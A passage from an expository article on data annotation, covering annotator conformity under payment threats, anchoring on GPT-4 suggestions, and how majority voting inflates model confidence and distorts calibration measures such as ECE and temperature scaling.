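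Annotators who could earn the bonus spent 3.1 seconds on each photograph, and the others spent 2.5. Many platforms instead push people to work faster. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes work screens that show annotators how long they are taking, and argues that such features favour speed over reflection. There is less evidence about how time pressure affects the labels themselves, though Beck and colleagues cite a finding that people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they have little time to decide.

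### The cost of disagreeing

Miceli and Posada studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They read 210 instruction documents, interviewed 55 workers, managers and requesters (the clients who order the labels), and observed the work. Some of the documents contained threats, such as a warning that annotators "providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid".

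In practice, low quality often meant that a label differed from the requester's view. "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines," an engineer at a company that buys labels said. One annotator said that in a task on hateful posts, the requester would not regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latin American would. He said the requester marked answers as wrong if they didn't match its own criteria.

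The platforms checked annotators by giving them the same item twice and by comparing their answers with existing labels. Workers said the platforms also compared annotators' answers with one another and treated the most common answer as correct. Workers' groups circulated guides that helped members give the majority answer.

This last check could hide disagreement among annotators. Suppose that 70% of annotators consider a comment abusive, and that a platform pays for an answer only if it matches the majority of nine other annotators. If those nine answer honestly, their majority will be "abusive" about 90% of the time. An annotator who finds the comment harmless therefore has about a 10% chance of being paid for saying so and a 90% chance of being paid for calling it abusive. If all three dissenters on a panel of ten realise this and vote accordingly, the vote will be ten to none, even though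 three members still find the comment harmless.

Recruitment affects how strong this pressure is, separately from any effect of annotators' backgrounds on their opinions. A project manager at the Argentine company said that it preferred not to hire applicants who might find work elsewhere. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average when the country's minimum wage was around $1 a month, and they lost their earnings if a platform banned them before they had earned enough to withdraw. Two projects with the same question and fee could collect different labels because a ban would harm one group of annotators much more than the other.

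Interviews and documents can show that annotators had a reason to conform and a way to do so. Miceli and Posada didn't compare labels collected with and without the threats, so we can't tell from their study how many answers the threats changed.

### A review of 346 papers

For *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues reviewed papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven academic venues covering machine learning, language technology, human–computer interaction and AI ethics. They started with almost 31,000 papers. A keyword search reduced these to 3,043, a check of titles and abstracts to 489, and a reading of the full texts to 346. Three researchers then grouped the remaining papers by theme.

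More than half of the 346 papers came from two venues for human–computer interaction, where researchers often study working conditions. Munir and colleagues applied a stricter keyword filter to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which left only 18 papers from it. They also excluded journals. The review is a good guide to what researchers have argued about annotation, but it doesn't combine the studies' results to estimate the size of any effect.

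In "performative alignment", annotators give the answer they think the requester wants so that they won't lose pay. Munir and colleagues write that the threat of non-payment "forces" workers to suppress their own views, and cite three studies. One of these, by Miceli and Posada, supports the weaker claim that annotators may do this and have good reason to.

Human work is also shifting from labelling to checking, in which a machine proposes a label and a person approves or corrects it. According to Munir and colleagues, people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more mental effort. They add that when machines generate millions of items, people can check only a small sample, so the human involvement becomes mostly symbolic.

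Munir and colleagues also interpret this politically. They describe the single recorded answer as a form of "epistemic erasure" and as a choice about whose knowledge counts. Using two Sanskrit terms, they say the field pursues *niti*, or correct procedure, at the expense of *nyaya*, or justice in people's actual lives. The reviewed studies can support factual premises of this argument, such as that annotators fear bans, but they can't settle the moral question of whether a majority vote wrongs the people it outvotes.

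The review's references also need checking. For the claim that matching tasks to annotators' cognitive skills raises accuracy by 5% to 20%, the review cites a paper on voice assistants. A paper on cognitive skills by some of the same researchers is two entries further down the reference list.

### Checking a machine's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it in a task with no obvious right answers. Their main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, with five people per excerpt. One group worked unaided. Three others received suggestions from GPT-4 as a plain list, as a list with a note that it came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

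Without seeing the suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions, compared with 38% when the answers were already highlighted. A majority found the theme that people based their decisions on data in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with a list of suggestions. A researcher using the labels made with the list would have drawn a different conclusion about why New Yorkers got vaccinated.

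The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and missed and wrongly added themes both lower the score.

These annotators were paying attention to the task. They took at least as long as the unaided group and did about as well on hidden questions that tested whether they understood it. With 20 themes to consider, some may have accepted a suggestion because it pointed out something they had missed. The experiment can't show which set of labels is better, but it does show that five people who have all seen the same suggestion don't provide five independent opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked unaided.

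Beck and colleagues studied a task with right answers, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. A project's error rate may therefore depend on whom it recruits, even when the answers are not open to reasonable dispute.

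One way to detect anchoring is to have some annotators label a sample of the items without suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues did, and compare their labels with those of annotators who saw the suggestions. Measuring agreement only among annotators who saw the suggestions can't reveal anchoring, because anchoring increases their agreement.

### When annotators ask a chatbot

Annotators can also consult a language model without telling anyone. This is hard to measure because a label copied from a chatbot looks the same as one the annotator thought about. Hidden test questions are a poor way to detect it, since they usually have obvious answers that a capable model will get right.

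As noted earlier, about a third of ten-person panels split at least seven to three even when the public is evenly divided. Suppose four of the ten annotators copy the same chatbot's answer, so that the file records ten votes but only seven separate judgements. Those four always vote together, so a majority of seven or more needs only at least three of the other six to agree with them. The chance of a split at least that lopsided rises to 66%.

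Using different chatbots might not help much. Schroeder and colleagues found that the themes chosen by GPT-4 and by Llama, a model from another company, matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the unaided majority (0.47 and 0.44). Methods like Dawid and Skene's could make the problem worse, because they would tend to treat the four copied answers as independent confirmation and rate the copiers as especially reliable.

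### Two votes of seven to three

Suppose ten annotators see a photograph of a ramp without a handrail, and their only instruction is Laux and colleagues' vague standard. Seven call the entrance barrier-free and three don't. Ten other annotators are asked whether they personally find the comment "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and seven say yes and three say no. Both votes have the same entropy and would give a model the same soft label.

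The ten annotators may agree completely about what the photograph of the ramp shows. The instruction didn't mention handrails, and three of them assumed that a ramp needs one. The requester should decide whether it does, add that to the instruction, and have the photograph labelled again. If the requester adopts the rule that Laux and colleagues based on German building codes, all ten should answer "not barrier-free", and the original majority will have been wrong.

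All ten annotators who read the comment understood the question, but three of them are harder to offend, and more information would not change their answers. The project should keep the seven-to-three split, and ask more people if it needs to know how a wider public would divide. Telling annotators to count mockery as offensive could make the vote unanimous, but three of them would then be reporting a reaction they didn't have.

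A drop in disagreement under a new rule doesn't prove that the old instruction was unclear, because the rule can also produce agreement among annotators who understood the instruction but held different opinions. Wulczyn and colleagues chose the wording on which their annotators agreed most, which is a sensible way to find a clear question but can also favour one that leaves less room for opinion. Asking annotators what they took the question to mean is more informative. If three of ten say they were looking for a handrail and the other seven say it never occurred to them, the instruction needs work. If all ten describe the question in the same way and still answer differently, a clearer instruction is unlikely to help.

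Many requesters would want a rule for the comment as well, and some would be right to. *Discipline and Label* (2024) describes Röttger and Hovy's distinction between tasks that encourage annotators to give their own opinion and tasks that restrict them to the requester's criteria. A social media company that enforces one policy on millions of posts needs the second kind. For example, Facebook's public standards leave moderators to decide what counts as glorifying violence, but Laux and colleagues report that the company also gave them unpublished rules on how to handle graphic images. A moderator who ignores such a rule has made a mistake, even if they sincerely disagree with it. Training and trial rounds are legitimate for the same reason. For *SOLD* (2022), a dataset of offensive tweets in Sinhala, the researchers ran a pilot with their annotators and used the feedback to improve the guidelines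 before the main task of labelling 10,000 tweets.

Clear instructions are the right way to reduce disagreement when the data's purpose determines what should count and everyone who uses the label will read it as "breaks this rule". Anyone who later reads the same label as "people find this offensive" will be misled. Even a strict checklist leaves some room for personal judgement, as Röttger and Hovy point out, and it reflects the views of whoever wrote it. Miceli and Posada found a task whose instructions told annotators not to count a certain kind of antisemitic image as racist, so agreement among annotators on that task would show that they had followed the instructions.

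## How majority voting inflates a model's confidence

Suppose a project has settled its instructions, and 70% of the people it could hire would call a certain kind of comment abusive. Hiring more of them to label each comment doesn't change that 70%, but it raises the share of such comments that the majority vote labels "abusive". A model trained on the voted labels learns that higher share instead of the 70%.

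### From 70% to 92%

Take three annotators who each say "abusive" with probability 0.7, independently of one another. The majority says "abusive" if all three do, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The total is 0.784. For any odd number of annotators m and any share p, the formula is

P(majority says yes) = Σ C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (m + 1)/2 to m

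where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the m annotators say yes. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, use the same formula to work out how many errors survive a vote when every item has a true label.

| Share who would say "abusive" | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
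| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

Majority voting lowers shares that are below half, so if 30% of people find a comment abusive, an eleven-person panel will label it abusive only 8% of the time. Voting never moves a share from one side of 50% to the other. A model that learns the inflated figures will therefore still give the right label for each comment the higher probability, and measuring its accuracy won't reveal the problem.

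The model learns these figures because they minimise the usual training penalty, cross-entropy. Suppose it can't tell a thousand comments of this kind apart and gives them all the same probability s of being abusive. If a share r of them are labelled "abusive", the average penalty is −r ln s − (1 − r) ln(1 − s), which is smallest when s equals r. With eleven annotators per comment, about 922 of the thousand get that label, so the model learns to predict 0.92. If a second project used three annotators per comment, its model would predict 0.78 for the same comments. Training on the individual votes would have led either model to predict 0.70.

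Both models match their own training labels perfectly, but their confidence is misleading when read as a forecast of what a person will think. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) measures this kind of overconfidence by comparing a model's confidence with an answer drawn at random from the annotators. On these comments, a randomly chosen annotator would disagree with the first model 30% of the time, although its stated confidence implies only 8%.

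A model that can tell every comment apart may become even more overconfident. The penalty on a single comment keeps falling as the model's confidence in the recorded label approaches 100%, so if the model memorises its training data, training can push its confidence above 92%. If it were trained on the separate votes, its confidence would settle at the share of votes the label received on that comment.

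### The direction of a rule and its scale

In *How Many Labelers Do You Have?* (2022), Cheng, Asi and Duchi worked out how majority voting affects a simple model. They represent each item as a list of numbers called features. All m annotators share one linear rule, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An annotator says yes with probability 1/(1 + e^−score), the logistic function. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.85 gives 70%, and 2.2 gives 90%.

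In a toy example, each insult in a comment adds 1 to its score and each apology subtracts 1. A comment with one more insult than apologies scores 1, and 73% of annotators call it abusive. If we double both weights, the comment scores 2 and the figure rises to 88%. Comments with equal numbers of insults and apologies still score 0, so the dividing line stays the same. The ratio between the weights is the rule's direction, which determines the preferred label for every comment, and their overall size is its scale, which determines how confident the rule is.

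Cheng, Asi and Duchi compare two ways of estimating the weights from n items. Both use logistic regression, the standard method for fitting such a rule, but one treats each annotator's vote as a separate example and the other uses only the majority label for each item. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, both methods find the right direction given enough items. Training on all the votes also recovers the right scale, while training on majority labels gives a scale that is too large and grows roughly as the square root of m, the number of votes per item.

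The square root comes from the arithmetic of voting. On average, the yes votes exceed half the panel by m(p − ½), which grows in proportion to m, while the chance variation in the count, √(mp(1 − p)), grows only as √m. The ratio of the lead to the chance variation therefore grows as √m. For the 70% comments, the score rises from 1.29 (78.4%) with three annotators to 2.47 (92.2%) with eleven. That is a factor of 1.91, which matches the square root of 11/3.

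Voting also discards some information about direction. Going from one annotator per item to sixteen cuts the variance of the estimated direction about sixteenfold if the model is trained on every vote, but only about fourfold if it is trained on voted labels. A voted label helps locate the dividing line only when the vote could have gone either way, and with larger panels fewer items are close enough to an even split for that.

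Voted labels are almost as efficient as separate votes when a great many items lie near the dividing line, but the gap widens when few do. In very easy problems, adding annotators can produce voted labels that a line separates perfectly. Larger weights then always reduce the penalty, so the weights have no best scale and the estimates become unstable.

Wei and colleagues conclude that keeping votes separate is preferable when annotators make many errors or when there are few annotators. This doesn't contradict Cheng, Asi and Duchi's result, although it seems to, because the two analyses differ. Wei and colleagues assume that an annotator's chance of making an error depends only on an item's true label, and they compare upper limits on the model's error rather than the error itself. Cheng, Asi and Duchi let the annotator's chance of error vary with an item's distance from the dividing line.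 To apply either result, a project needs some idea of which items its annotators find hard.

### Why the original share is hard to recover

With eleven independent annotators, a project could use the table above to convert 92.2% back to 70%, but it has to know how many people voted. If 78.4% of comments of some kind are labeled "abusive", the labels could come from single annotators, 78.4% of whom object, from panels of three drawn from a public in which 70% object, or from panels of eleven drawn from a public in which about 61% object.

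Cheng, Asi and Duchi prove a general version of this. For any other scale and any other number of annotators, some curve linking scores to probabilities would produce exactly the same pattern of voted labels, so no amount of such data is enough to tell which combination is right. The separate votes don't have this problem because they show directly how the annotators split.

Adding annotators makes the majority label more reliable but makes it harder to work out what share of people agree with it, even when a project knows the number of annotators and the correct curve. A panel of 101 would label a comment "abusive" more than 99.99% of the time whether 70% or 80% of people thought it was, so the labels would be almost useless for distinguishing the two cases. In the Gaussian case, the variance of even the best estimate of the weights grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of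 annotators, so quadrupling the panel roughly doubles it or more. This loss of information also limits how well the model's confidence can be corrected after training.

### When voting is the safer choice

The case for keeping all the votes depends on the model having the right curve, but real annotators may not follow the logistic function. Suppose they become careless with extremely abusive comments, perhaps because they stop reading, and only 60% mark them as abusive when the curve predicts 99%. Logistic regression penalises the model heavily for each dissenting vote on these comments, because the curve makes such votes very unlikely. Training may reduce the penalty by tilting the dividing line, which causes the model to mislabel ordinary comments. Taking the majority vote of 101 annotators first would label about 98% of the extreme comments "abusive" and remove most of the misleading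 evidence.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi found this kind of robustness in their own model. When the assumed curve is wrong, training on all the votes leaves an error in the estimated direction that shrinks with more items but not with more annotators per item. With voted labels, the error keeps shrinking as annotators are added, so voting can give a better estimate, though it gives a worse one when the model describes the annotators well.

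Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, make a stronger case for voting. They consider yes/no problems in which some linear rule picks the more likely label for every item. They prove that for any of the usual training penalties, there are data on which a linear model trained on single votes learns a rule almost at right angles to the correct one, which makes it close to useless. If the model trains on voted labels instead, it approaches the correct rule as the number of annotators increases.

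The examples for the yes/no case are deliberately awkward, but with three or more labels, random answers in an arbitrarily small region of the data can make the fitted direction wrong, even if the features are Gaussian and annotators follow the logistic curve everywhere else. Training on majority-vote labels again leads to the right rule in the limit.

Cheng and Duchi illustrate this with a simulation that has three labels and two features. The simulated annotators follow the standard curve near the centre of the data, but further out their scores shrink to a tenth of what they should be. The researchers tried panels of 1 to 1,024 annotators on 10,000 items. They also ran a version with a fixed total of 640,000 votes, so larger panels labelled fewer items. They repeated each setting 100 times. As the theory predicts, the rule learned from voted labels approached the correct one as panels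 grew.

This argument has two important limits. Most of the guarantees apply as the number of annotators goes to infinity, but most projects have three to five, and Cheng and Duchi list results for small panels as an open problem. The guarantees also assume that the model can represent the best possible rule.

The robustness also applies only to which label the model prefers. Under the theorem that guarantees the right direction for three or more labels, the scale of the weights grows without limit, so the model becomes more and more certain. That may be acceptable for a spam filter that only has to put messages in the right folder, but it is a problem for anyone who plans to act on the model's confidence.

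Some combined labels keep more information than a majority vote. Cheng and Duchi also study ranking, where each annotator compares two of several items. They prove that no convex penalty (the kind that is easiest to minimise) applied to single comparisons reliably recovers their chosen ranking of three or more items, but that a simple method works after combining enough comparisons. The combined label records how often each item beat the others. This result supports combining judgements, but not keeping only the winner.

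Cheng, Asi and Duchi propose a way to get the advantages of both. A project would first estimate the direction, then use the individual votes to learn how the share of yes answers changes with the score, and finally refit the rule to all the votes using the learned curve. If the estimated curve is accurate enough, this restores the sixteenfold gain from sixteen annotators. The method takes more work than majority voting and requires the individual votes.

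### Birds, photographs and simulated annotators

Cheng, Asi and Duchi tested their predictions on three datasets. The first, BlueBirds, has 108 images of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with labels from 39 crowdworkers for each image. The researchers used an existing image-recognition network to turn the images into features, which they condensed to 25 numbers per image. For every panel size from 1 to 35, they trained one model on all the votes and one on majority-vote labels, and tested both on images left out of training. They ran the experiment 100 times.

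They measured each model's classification error and calibration error. Classification error was the share of annotators who disagreed with the model's preferred label, so it can't reach zero when annotators disagree with each other. Calibration error was the distance between the model's probability and the share of annotators who said yes, after both were converted to the scores described above. Both models classified better as the number of annotators grew. The model trained on all the votes had clearly lower errors of both kinds.

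The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, each labelled by about 50 people. The researchers turned it into ten yes/no problems, such as whether the picture shows a cat. More than 80% of the photographs had unanimous labels, and on the full set the two methods performed almost equally. The researchers therefore narrowed the test to 441 photographs on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. On these photographs, adding annotators again reduced the classification error of both methods, but by less with voted labels.

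The result on the full set matters as much as the one on the hard photographs. Aggregation doesn't change a unanimous vote, so a project whose annotators nearly always agree gains little from keeping every vote. The hard photographs make up less than 5% of the collection, so an average over all items could easily hide what happens to them.

The researchers wanted real votes for a larger test, but the creators of ImageNet, a well-known image collection, no longer had theirs. The researchers instead simulated annotators for the 60,000 images of the original CIFAR-10, using a neural network whose accuracy they could adjust. This let them include the methods of Dawid and Skene and of Whitehill and colleagues. Both methods led to lower test error than majority voting, and the error was lower still when the model trained on their probabilities rather than on the single winning label. Training on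 all the individual votes gave the lowest test error.

That last comparison favours the individual votes, because the simulated annotators followed the kind of rule the model was fitting. It also measured classification error against a known answer, not calibration. The evidence about confidence on real votes therefore comes from 108 birds and a few hundred difficult photographs, with simple models trained on ready-made features. The results agree with the theory, but they don't establish that the square-root law holds for a large neural network trained on millions of comments.

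### When annotators err together

The derivation assumes that annotators answer independently. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence or habits of thought can lead people to the same mistake even if they never influence one another.

A common way to handle this is to replace the number of annotators with a smaller effective number. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of annotators and ρ is the correlation between any two votes. If ρ is 0.2, eleven annotators count as about 3.7 independent ones, and the majority says "abusive" about 80% of the time instead of 92%. Adding annotators eventually stops making a difference. According to *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013), a large group with correlation ρ behaves like 1/ρ independent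 voters, or five here, so the majority of even an enormous panel would say "abusive" only about 84% of the time.

Correlated votes therefore inflate confidence less, but only because the extra votes add less information. If all eleven annotators copied the same chatbot, the majority label would be "abusive" exactly as often as the chatbot's label was. Majority voting would then neither inflate confidence nor protect against the chatbot's mistakes. Votes from panels of language models are also correlated, though less completely. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items and found that they were worth about two independent judges.

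The effective number is only an approximation. Suppose a model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of comment, one that 90% of people find abusive and one that 50% do. The average is 70%, and the correlation between two votes on the same comment is about 0.19. The formula again predicts that a majority of eleven people will vote "abusive" about 80% of the time. The true figure is 75%, because the majority almost always calls the first kind abusive and does so half the time for the second.

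The formula can also fail in the other direction. It implicitly assumes that a new panel judges each comment. Suppose instead that the same eleven people judge every comment, and each always gives the same answer to mockery. If eight of them object to it, every mocking comment is labeled "abusive", and the model learns a confidence of 100%. A model trained on the separate votes would learn 73%, the share of the panel that objects. If the panel is chosen at random from a public in which 70% object, most of its members will object 92% of the time. In the other 8% of cases, the model learns with 100% confidence that mockery is not abusive.

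Annotators who apply different standards also violate the assumption of a shared rule. Cheng, Asi and Duchi allow annotators to differ in how reliably they follow the rule, but assume that they all give the features the same relative weights. If one group cares about insults and another about mockery, there is no single set of relative weights to recover. Majority voting tends to favour the larger group's rule, and training on all the votes produces a blend that may describe neither group.

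The Gaussian assumption is the easiest to relax. The square-root growth in scale also holds for some other distributions, if the part of the data that determines the score is independent of the rest. Word counts in real comments are unlikely to meet that condition, and Cheng and Duchi's examples show that the direction can be badly wrong without it.

### Inflated compared with what?

The 92% figure is inflated only if the annotators' 70% is the standard. If the item has a true label, 92% may be the better figure. Suppose eleven annotators each independently identify a bird correctly 70% of the time. Their majority is then right 92% of the time, so a model confidence of 92% accurately reflects how far to trust the label.

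In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested this on 39 datasets with human votes and reference answers. They treated the winning label's share of the vote as the probability that the label was correct. On average these shares were too low, missing the actual accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method tended to be too high. In one dataset, where ten people judged whether each of 800 statements followed from a text, the vote shares were off by 16.9 points and Dawid and Skene's probabilities by 6.8.

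When Singer and colleagues gave the same 800 statements to a panel of language models, the vote shares were off by only 1.5 points and Dawid and Skene's probabilities by 8.9. One plausible explanation is that the models made many of the same errors, so a large majority among them was weaker evidence than a large majority among people.

Even where a true label exists, a single accuracy figure for all the voted labels hides how much accuracy varies with the winning margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right once the votes are known as 1/(1 + (q/p)ᵈ), where p is each voter's accuracy, q is 1 − p, and d is the winning margin. For eleven annotators who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time on average, but a six-to-five vote is right 70% of the time and a unanimous one more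 than 99.9%.

Like Condorcet's argument, the formula assumes that annotators are right more often than not. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) shows how much the result depends on this assumption. If we think annotators are as likely to be mostly wrong as mostly right, the majority has a one-in-two chance of being correct, whatever the vote. If we mildly expect them to be right two thirds of the time, a three-to-one vote gives the majority a two-in-three chance of being correct.

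For the abusive comments, it is harder to say what the 92% would be a probability of. Singer and colleagues included toxicity data among their 39 datasets, but a reference answer about toxicity is itself somebody's judgement. If a vote share looks too low when compared with that answer, it may only mean that the crowd and the person who wrote the answer key tend to agree.

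## What "calibrated" means when people disagree

A model is commonly called calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that "event" can mean either that the model's answer is correct or that a person who looks at the item gives that answer. The difference hardly matters when everyone agrees about an item, but it changes the probability a model should report for the comment that seven annotators called abusive and three did not.

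### Two standards for one number

Call the model's preferred label for an item ŷ, the voted label y*, and the answer of one randomly chosen annotator a. A model has voted-label calibration if, for every confidence level p,

P(y* = ŷ | confidence is p) = p

So on the items where its confidence is 70%, the model picks the voted label 70% of the time. A model has annotator calibration if

P(a = ŷ | confidence is p) = p

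On the items where its confidence is 70%, an average of 70% of annotators then agree with it.

Suppose a model can identify 1,000 comments that ten annotators voted seven to three to call "abusive", and it gives them all the same confidence in that label. The recorded label is always "abusive", so voted-label calibration requires 100% confidence. A randomly chosen annotator agrees with that label only 70% of the time, so annotator calibration requires 70%. Further training cannot make the model meet both standards on these comments.

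Averaging over a mixed group of comments can hide the conflict. Suppose nine out of ten annotators called each of 80 comments abusive, and four out of ten called each of another 20 abusive. A model that assigns all 100 comments an 80% probability of being abusive matches the voted label on 80 of them. The average share of annotators who agree with it is (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4) / 100, which is also 80%. The model meets both standards, although 80% is the wrong share for every comment. A stricter version of annotator calibration rules this out by requiring the model's probability for each label to equal the share of annotators who chose it, item by item.

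### The usual error score penalises a perfect forecast

Researchers mostly measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, for example from 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by how many predictions it contains:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

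Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. "Correct" normally means agreeing with the voted label.

Suppose annotators unanimously called 500 comments abusive and split seven to three on another 500. One model assigns confidences that match these shares, 100% and 70%. Its preferred label always matches the majority vote, so the second bin has an accuracy of 100% against a confidence of 70%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. Another model assigns 100% to everything and has an ECE of 0. If we instead check each comment against a randomly chosen annotator, the first model's ECE is about 0 and the second's is about 0.15.

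Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed this on real votes, using about 1,500 of ChaosNLI's inference items, each with a hundred judgements. They compared RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, with an "oracle" that reported the human label distribution for each item. RoBERTa picked the majority label 74% of the time and had an ECE of 0.14, while the oracle picked it every time and had an ECE of 0.25. Since the oracle's accuracy was 100%, an error of 0.25 means that its average confidence, and so the average share of votes for the majority label, was 75%.

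The gap is large partly because the ChaosNLI items were chosen for their close votes. On photographs that nearly everyone labels the same way, an oracle's ECE would be close to zero. But the result shows that a low ECE is not a reason to trust a model's probabilities as a description of what people think.

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with the human votes directly:

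- The distribution error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. It runs from 0 to 1.
- The entropy error is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes. A negative value means that the model is more decisive than people are.
- The ranking score is the proportion of items on which the model puts the labels in the same order of popularity as the annotators.

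If a model assigns 90% to "abusive" for the seven-to-three comment, its distribution error is 0.2, its entropy error is 0.47 − 0.88 = −0.41 bits, and its ranking is right. If it assigns 30%, its distribution error is 0.4, its entropy error is 0 because a 30/70 split has the same entropy as a 70/30 split, and its ranking is wrong. Baan and colleagues regard the distribution error as the strictest and most informative of the three.

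These measures need many votes per item. Even if a model correctly predicted that exactly 70% of the public found a comment abusive, its average distribution error would be about 0.11 against panels of ten and about 0.04 against panels of a hundred, purely because panels vary by chance. The averaged form of annotator calibration needs fewer votes per item, since this variation largely cancels out over thousands of items.

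### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks had become worse calibrated even as they made fewer classification errors, and that temperature scaling, a very simple fix, often worked best.

A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before the conversion. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 2.2 gives the preferred label a probability of 90%. A temperature of 2 halves the difference and lowers the probability to 75%, a temperature of 2.6 lowers it to 70%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to about 99%. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

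Researchers choose the temperature that minimises cross-entropy, the penalty described in the previous section, on items kept out of training. The result depends on which labels they use. Suppose the model reports 90% confidence in the majority label for a set of comments on which annotators split seven to three. With voted labels, cross-entropy on these comments keeps falling as confidence rises, as it does in training, so a low temperature fits better. With the annotators' separate votes, cross-entropy is lowest at 70% confidence, which requires a temperature of 2.6.

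But the same temperature applies to every item. Confident mistakes incur large penalties and favour a higher temperature, so the fitted value is a compromise between the model's mistakes and the contested items. Fitting to voted labels can lower a model's confidence, but by less than the annotators' votes would justify.

### Three clusters of points

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) gives an artificial example where confidence does go up. The data are points on a plane in three clusters. Annotators always agree about the two outer clusters but split 70% to 30% between two labels for every point in the middle one, so the voted label there is always the same. The researchers trained a small neural network on the voted labels and used additional voted labels to choose a temperature.

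| Error measured against | Before temperature scaling | After |
|---|---|---|
| Voted labels | 3.25% | 1.11% |
| Randomly chosen annotators | 6.26% | 9.64% |

The chosen temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. If the clusters are equally large, a network completely certain about everything would have an error of 10% against the annotators, and temperature scaling moved this network's error most of the way to that level. Anyone who checked only the voted labels would have seen a clear improvement. Two other standard recalibration methods had almost the same result.

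Tao and colleagues call agreement with a randomly chosen annotator "true-label" calibration. This is the averaged form of annotator calibration, but the name is unfortunate because one person's answer to a contested question isn't the truth in any ordinary sense.

Their remedy is to keep the trained model and change the labels used to recalibrate it. They tested several versions:

- With the full label distribution for each item, they fitted either a single temperature or a more flexible formula, called Dirichlet calibration, that can adjust each label's score using all the others.
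- With individual votes, they drew one vote at random for each item and fitted a temperature to those.
- With only voted labels, they estimated the missing disagreement from the model's own doubt. If the model gives the voted labels an average probability of 80%, the method spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all the labels.

The second version needs little data. On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with about 50 labels each, one network had an error of 4.29% against annotators when its temperature was fitted to majority-vote labels. Fitting the temperature to one random vote per photograph reduced the error to 1.53%, and using all the votes reduced it to 1.51%. A single vote reveals little about one photograph, but over many contested photographs, minority answers appear in about the same proportion as among all the votes. The vote has to be random, so this doesn't work if a project has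 stored only the majority's answer and discarded the rest.

Tao and colleagues tested two networks on each of four datasets. Dirichlet calibration with full label distributions cut the error against annotators by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The smallest and largest reductions both came from the two skin-image datasets, whose annotators were simulated. The researchers generated each image's votes from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another, so every melanoma was equally ambiguous, no matter how clear the image was. Such data may suit a method that adjusts scores label by label. On the two datasets with real votes, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, the reductions were still 71% to 84%.

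As a control, the researchers fitted the same flexible formula to voted labels. It usually did no better than a single temperature and often did slightly worse, so the gain came from the labels and not from the extra flexibility. The version that needs only voted labels was less dependable, with reductions ranging from 9% to 77%. It works to the extent that the model is unsure about the same things people disagree about.

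### When lower confidence makes the match worse

A model can be unsure for reasons unrelated to disagreement. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) studies a model that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Panels of judges decide these cases by majority vote, and the votes are public. In the test set, the judges were unanimous on 1,463 of 1,575 alleged violations.

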